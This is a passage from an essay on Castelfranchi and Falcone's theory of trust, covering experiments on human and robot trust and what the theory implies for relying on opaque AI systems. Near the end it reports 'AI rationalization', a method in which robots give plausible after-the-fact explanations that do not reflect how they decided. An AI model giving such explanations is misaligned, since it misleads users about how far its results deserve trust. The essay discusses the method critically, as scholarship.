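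An atmosphere of trust is harder to fit into the theory, because the feeling isn't directed at a particular trustee or task. Fell and Bruza's theory starts from such a feeling, which they call proto-trust, an intuitive sense of how well one's surroundings meet one's standards of safety. They hold that people turn it into trust in someone by attributing it to that person, and they point out that the attribution may be mistaken. A newcomer to a friendly village might feel so safe there that he trusts a dishonest salesman at the door. In Castelfranchi's terms, his ease would be real, but he would have attributed it to the wrong thing.

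### Tests with faces and tax authorities

Fell and Bruza tested whether giving reasons for a first impression strengthens it. They recruited 270 people online and showed each of them one of three computer-generated faces, designed to look trustworthy, neutral or untrustworthy. Participants saw the face for one second and rated the trust they felt from 0 to 100. They then spent 45 seconds writing down reasons. One group had to explain why the face looked trustworthy, another why it looked untrustworthy, and a third could explain whichever view they had taken. Finally, they saw the face again for as long as they liked and gave a second rating after "thinking carefully". About 30 people were assigned to each of the nine combinations of face and instruction.

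Trust changed significantly between the two ratings only among people who saw the untrustworthy face and explained why it looked untrustworthy. They trusted it less the second time (p = 0.012). People who explained why the trustworthy face looked trustworthy trusted it somewhat more, but the change was not significant (p = 0.064). These p-values correspond to one-sided tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would double them. With nine comparisons, there is also about a 37% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level even if giving reasons has no effect.

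A comparison between groups gives somewhat better support. Among people who saw the untrustworthy face, those who explained why it looked untrustworthy changed their ratings differently from those who had to explain why it looked trustworthy (p = 0.015, again one-sided). So the reasons people look for may affect how much they trust afterwards. But every participant wrote reasons and had a longer second look, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of looking again.

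In their written answers, about half of the participants mentioned the face's expression or features, 17% mentioned their own emotional reaction, and 18% reported a general sense that they could not explain. In the two conditions where the strengthening effect appeared, people who mentioned their emotional reaction showed a weaker or reversed effect. Fell and Bruza suggest that these people recognised the feeling as their own and did not attribute it to the face. That would agree with Dunn and Schweitzer's results, but only 46 people across all nine conditions gave this answer, so the groups were very small.

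The experiment tests Fell and Bruza's own theory. It resembles Castelfranchi's bottom-up route because participants reacted quickly and were then asked for beliefs to explain their reaction. However, nobody measured a bodily reaction, and the participants had no task to entrust to the face. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a stronger feeling produces a stronger belief, which is the central claim in Castelfranchi's account of feeling as evidence.

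A University of Vienna project on tax authorities is more closely connected to the book but tests even less of the mechanism. It adopted Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between reason-based and implicit trust. It defined implicit trust as an automatic, unintentional and unconscious reaction to a stimulus, which excludes feelings that begin with a thought. Under the project's definition, reason-based trust also depends on whether the trustor and trustee have the same goals, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone require only that the trustee's action serve the trustor's goal. For example, a passenger can trust a taxi driver to get her to a wedding even if he cares only about the fare.

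Eva Hofmann, Katharina Gangl and colleagues used the distinction in two experiments with 261 taxpayers, published in *Law & Policy* in 2014. The participants read descriptions of a tax authority that varied its coercive power (for example, lenient or severe penalties), its legitimate power (for example, transparent or obscure procedures), or both. The researchers expected legitimate power to increase reason-based trust and coercion to reduce implicit trust, but coercion did not reduce implicit trust. Coercion affected reason-based trust and people's stated intention to pay when the descriptions varied it alone, but not when they also varied legitimate power.

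Hofmann and colleagues followed this in 2017 with four experiments about taxes and insurance claims, on 120, 130, 368 and 102 students. Legitimate power increased reason-based trust, which helped to explain why people intended to cooperate. These results support the idea that people's trust responds to reasons such as fair and open procedures. We can learn little about feelings from them, because a written description of an imaginary tax office may not arouse any. The Vienna researchers used the distinction between the two forms of trust to study compliance, but did not test whether a feeling about the authority changes what people believe about it.

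## What does the distinction say about relying on AI that people cannot inspect?

A translation program built on a neural network is opaque, meaning its users cannot inspect or follow how it reaches its results. The woman with the contract sees one file go in and another come out. Castelfranchi and Falcone have written about trust in computers since the 1990s but have said little about opacity.

Castelfranchi ended *Affective Appraisal versus Cognitive Evaluation in Social Emotions and Interactions* by asking whether explicit evaluations and intuitive appraisals are useful when people deal with computers, or with each other through computers, and why. In *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust in information technology as "just an application" of their general theory. In their 2020 chapter, they say that people can trust instruments and technologies, and call trust "a way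 to exploit ignorance". That description suits opaque systems well, because someone who trusts a result can use it without knowing what produced it.

Castelfranchi and Falcone come closest to discussing modern AI in their work on robots. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi call for robots that make trustworthy use of their "superhuman computations", which are based on deep neural networks and large data sets. That gives designers a goal, but it doesn't tell users how to judge a robot whose computations they cannot follow. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), Falcone and Castelfranchi extend their theory to a world where people and artificial agents depend on each other and hold beliefs about each other's trustworthiness.

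### Can anyone trust a machine?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea behind them "conceptual nonsense". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument. On this view, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill towards the person trusting it or honours moral obligations to her. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to them. People can still rely on a chatbot, meaning they can act on the supposition that it will work.

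Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) reject the first premise, since they count reliance on tools as a basic, non-social form of trust.

Zanotti and colleagues object to accounts that base trust purely on estimates of performance by asking what separates trust from reliance. Castelfranchi and Falcone can answer that trust is an attitude as well as an act. If nobody nearby speaks her language, a traveller in a medical emergency may use a phone translator she thinks is poor. She relies on it without expecting a good result. Someone who has checked the same translator's work for years and expects it to do well trusts it. This difference is real, but it won't satisfy the objectors, since neither person expects goodwill from the translator.

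Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim in their 2000 paper that a trustor must have a "theory of the mind" of the trustee is harder to apply to AI. It makes sense for a human translator, but for a program without a mind, it can mean only a view of how the program tends to behave. Users may find it hard to think of a chatbot in such limited terms. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people apply social rules to machines and perceive personalities in them. In one study they cite, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This evidence shows how people regard AI but doesn't establish whether they are right.

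Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core, much like Castelfranchi and Falcone's division between non-social and social trust. On either view, the belief identified in the objection can still mislead users. Someone who thinks a chatbot means well may expect it to warn her about its mistakes, as a conscientious translator would. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, that expectation strengthens her belief about the chatbot's disposition, but she has no good reason for the expectation if the chatbot has no goodwill.

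### Grounds for reasoned trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone do not analyze opaque systems, but their model applies to them. None of the beliefs in the model concerns the trustee's inner process. Patients trust surgeons without being able to see inside a surgeon's brain, and if the woman with the contract had evidence for each belief, her trust in the program could be reasoned.

A track record gives her some of this evidence. But if she knows only that the program translated 65% of earlier contracts correctly, she cannot tell whether the failures came from difficult legal prose, dropped clauses or bad scans. Tests can separate these causes without anyone looking inside the program. A bilingual colleague could compare its results on easy and difficult clauses to judge its ability, and count omissions to judge its dependability. The colleague could also run the same contract as a clean file and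 a poor scan to judge the effect of conditions.

The tests also need to include enough clauses. Suppose the program translates 60 test clauses without dropping any. A program that drops one clause in 20 would do the same about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), but it would have only a 13% chance of translating a 40-clause contract without an omission (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). The woman originally estimated the program's dependability at 80%. To be 95% confident that its chance of translating the whole contract without an omission is at least that high, the colleague would need to see it translate about 540 clauses in a row without dropping any. These figures assume that omissions are independent and that the test clauses resemble those in her contract.

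Few users can run such tests, so most must rely on people who can. The woman then needs reasons to trust the tester's judgment of translation programs. An association of legal translators with no stake in sales would be a better source than the program's manufacturer.

Zanotti and colleagues describe a similar account of medical AI by Ferrario and co-authors. A doctor first relies on a system while updating her beliefs about it, both from experience and from exchanges with experts and other users. She trusts it once she relies on it without seeking more information. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, her reasoned trust may by then be turning into default trust. She could still defend her trust if asked. But if the manufacturer has changed the system or the hospital has begun to treat different patients, her reasons may be out of date, and because she relies on the system out of habit,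 she has no occasion to recheck them.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that the more evidence trustors have, the less they need to trust. This is compatible with Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, in which good test results raise the degree of trust, because those results strengthen the woman's beliefs and leave her less to take on faith.

### When manner takes the place of evidence

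A user without test results or expert advice may judge a system by how it writes or how it treats her. Fluent language is some evidence of a translation program's ability, since a program that writes broken English probably translates badly. But a fluent translation can still leave out a clause, and someone who cannot read the original won't notice.

Several experiments have measured reactions to competence and manner separately. The researchers usually use "cognitive trust" to mean trust based on competence and reliability, which is close to reasoned trust. Like management researchers, they often use "affective" or "emotional" trust to mean an emotional bond or an impression of warmth, not an appraisal.

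Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) ran one of the largest such studies, *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*. They had 373 Italians direct a small humanoid robot online as it built a tower of four blocks, with video clips showing it carry out their instructions. The robot either completed the tower or failed. An agreeable version stood up, gestured and said how great it was to work together, while a disagreeable one stayed seated and complained of boredom. The robot also either moved only the block a participant had asked for or went on to move the next one unasked. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 6 and chose how much of a new tower to leave to it.

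Average cognitive trust was 4.61 when the robot succeeded and 2.96 when it failed. Success also raised affective trust, from 3.10 to 3.86. The agreeable manner raised affective trust from 2.95 to 4.01 but had no significant effect on cognitive trust. When the researchers analysed both kinds of trust together, cognitive trust predicted how much people delegated (β = 0.345, p < 0.001) and affective trust did not (β = 0.011, p = 0.902).

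This result may not mean that users of an opaque system will ignore its manner when they decide whether to delegate. The participants had just watched the robot succeed or fail, but the woman with the contract cannot see whether her translation is right. Manner also affected delegation in combination with the robot's competence and initiative. When the robot was agreeable, people delegated more to a competent one if it had shown initiative (4.15 against 3.27 on a five-point scale) and less to an incompetent one if it had shown initiative (2.16 against 3.03). Initiative made no significant difference when the robot was disagreeable.

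Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a scale of 27 pairs of opposite adjectives, 18 for cognitive trust and nine for affective trust. They then showed 168 people conversations that ChatGPT had written about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict, with strong or weak cues for each kind of trust. Changing the affective cues had a large effect on overall trust when the cognitive cues, such as evidence of competence, were weak, but little effect when they were strong. However, the participants only read the conversations and had nothing at stake.

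A chatbot's manner can also affect what people believe about its competence. In a preliminary study, Shang and colleagues showed 44 people two chatbots' replies to a lonely user. On seven-point scales, the warmer chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust and 0.80 higher on cognitive trust. This resembles Castelfranchi's route from a feeling to a belief. But empathy is part of comforting a lonely person well, so the warmer chatbot may have deserved its higher rating for competence.

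Manor, Parush and Erel describe a clearer case in *Trust Interplay* (2025). In an earlier experiment by Manor and others, a robot resembling a desk lamp made attentive gestures, and participants inferred that it could also help with complex tasks, although the gestures were little evidence of that. In the new experiment, 30 students solved visual puzzles next to the same robot. It indicated correct answers to ten of them, mostly wrong answers to another ten and no answers to the rest. Seven of the ten who saw correct answers said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten who saw mostly wrong ones. Only one of the 30 said they would trust it to be there when they needed support. Competence therefore had no detectable effect on affective trust, although the experiment could easily have missed one with such small groups.

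Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, studied whether an agent's empathy changes how people react to its mistakes. They had 198 people watch an animated agent identify animals in five rounds of three pictures. The agent got every picture right in the first, third and fifth rounds and every picture wrong in the second and fourth. For half of the viewers, it used gestures and comments on its own performance to appear empathetic. Empathy did not raise trust overall, but it made trust swing less. After the first failure, cognitive trust (on a scale up to 56) fell to 19.6 with empathy and 16.0 without it. After the next success, it rose to 42.0 with empathy and 44.6 without it. Emotional trust followed the same pattern. Tsumura and Yamada regard steadier trust as more appropriate, but they did not check whether it better predicted the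 agent's next result.

The four experiments measured different things as affective or emotional trust:

| Experiment | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Cantucci and colleagues | whether the robot was friendly, pleasant and protective, and worked in synergy with them |
| Manor and colleagues | closeness and support, using a scale adapted from McAllister's research on colleagues |
| Shang and colleagues | whether the chatbot was, for example, empathetic, caring and patient |
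| Tsumura and Yamada | how well the words "secure", "comfortable" and "content" fitted the agent |

Competence raised affective trust for Cantucci and colleagues but not for Manor and colleagues, perhaps partly because people can find a capable robot pleasant without expecting it to support them. Tsumura and Yamada's measure is probably the closest to an appraisal because it includes comfort, whereas someone can judge a robot friendly without feeling anything and could give reasons for the judgement.

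People's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether their trust is affective or reasoned. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, researchers often measure cognitive, or reasoned, trust by whether people accept and act on a system's advice, but a user might do that just because the system puts her at ease. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either, so their stated trust was a poor guide to how much they relied on the AI.

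### Explanations and readable behaviour

Developers often try to overcome opacity by making a system explain its results. Suppose the translation program marks clause 12 of the contract with a comment that one word could mean either "may" or "must". If the comment reflects the calculation that produced the translation, the woman learns where an error is likely and can ask a lawyer to check that clause. If the program composes a plausible comment afterwards, she learns much less about how far to trust the translation, though she may feel just as reassured. She cannot tell which kind of comment she has by reading it. Either way, she could give the comment as a reason for her trust, so her trust would count as reasoned even if the reason were bad.

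Some roboticists deliberately produce explanations of the second kind. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez discusses a method called "AI rationalization", which generates the explanation a person might give for a similar action. Its developers want explanations that come quickly, make sense to non-experts and increase users' confidence, and they do not intend them to describe how the robot decided. Páez remarks that such robots are in a sense lying.

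Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether making AI more interpretable increases trust. More trust is not always better, because an explanation that exposes a fault should reduce it. It is more useful to test whether explanations help people accept correct results and reject wrong ones. Shang and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which people struggled to recognise an AI system's errors even with explanations.

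Páez argues that a similar problem affects robots whose behaviour people can easily read. Designers can give a robot humanlike speech and expressions so that users attribute beliefs and intentions to it. Users may then find its behaviour easier to follow and feel closer to it, while the factors that determine its decisions become even harder to see. A live display of the robot's actual decision process, by contrast, makes it harder to think of the robot as having a humanlike mind. Páez offers no experiment that measures both effects, and he considered the evidence that people attribute minds to robots inconclusive. The research that Everett and colleagues review makes it more plausible that people do so.

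Páez does not regard the two aims as incompatible in principle, and thinks the right balance depends on the robot's use and the risk. A lonely person may want a companion that seems to understand him, and may have no interest in its software. The healthcare staff responsible for him need to know whether its advice could harm him. In medicine, law and finance, Páez thinks a robot's stated reasons should match its decision process. Attributing a mind to a robot can still be useful for predicting simple actions. A patient who thinks a robot "wants" to hand her a cup will probably predict its next movement correctly, but thinking it "wants" her to get well gives her no reason to believe its advice about her medicine is correct.
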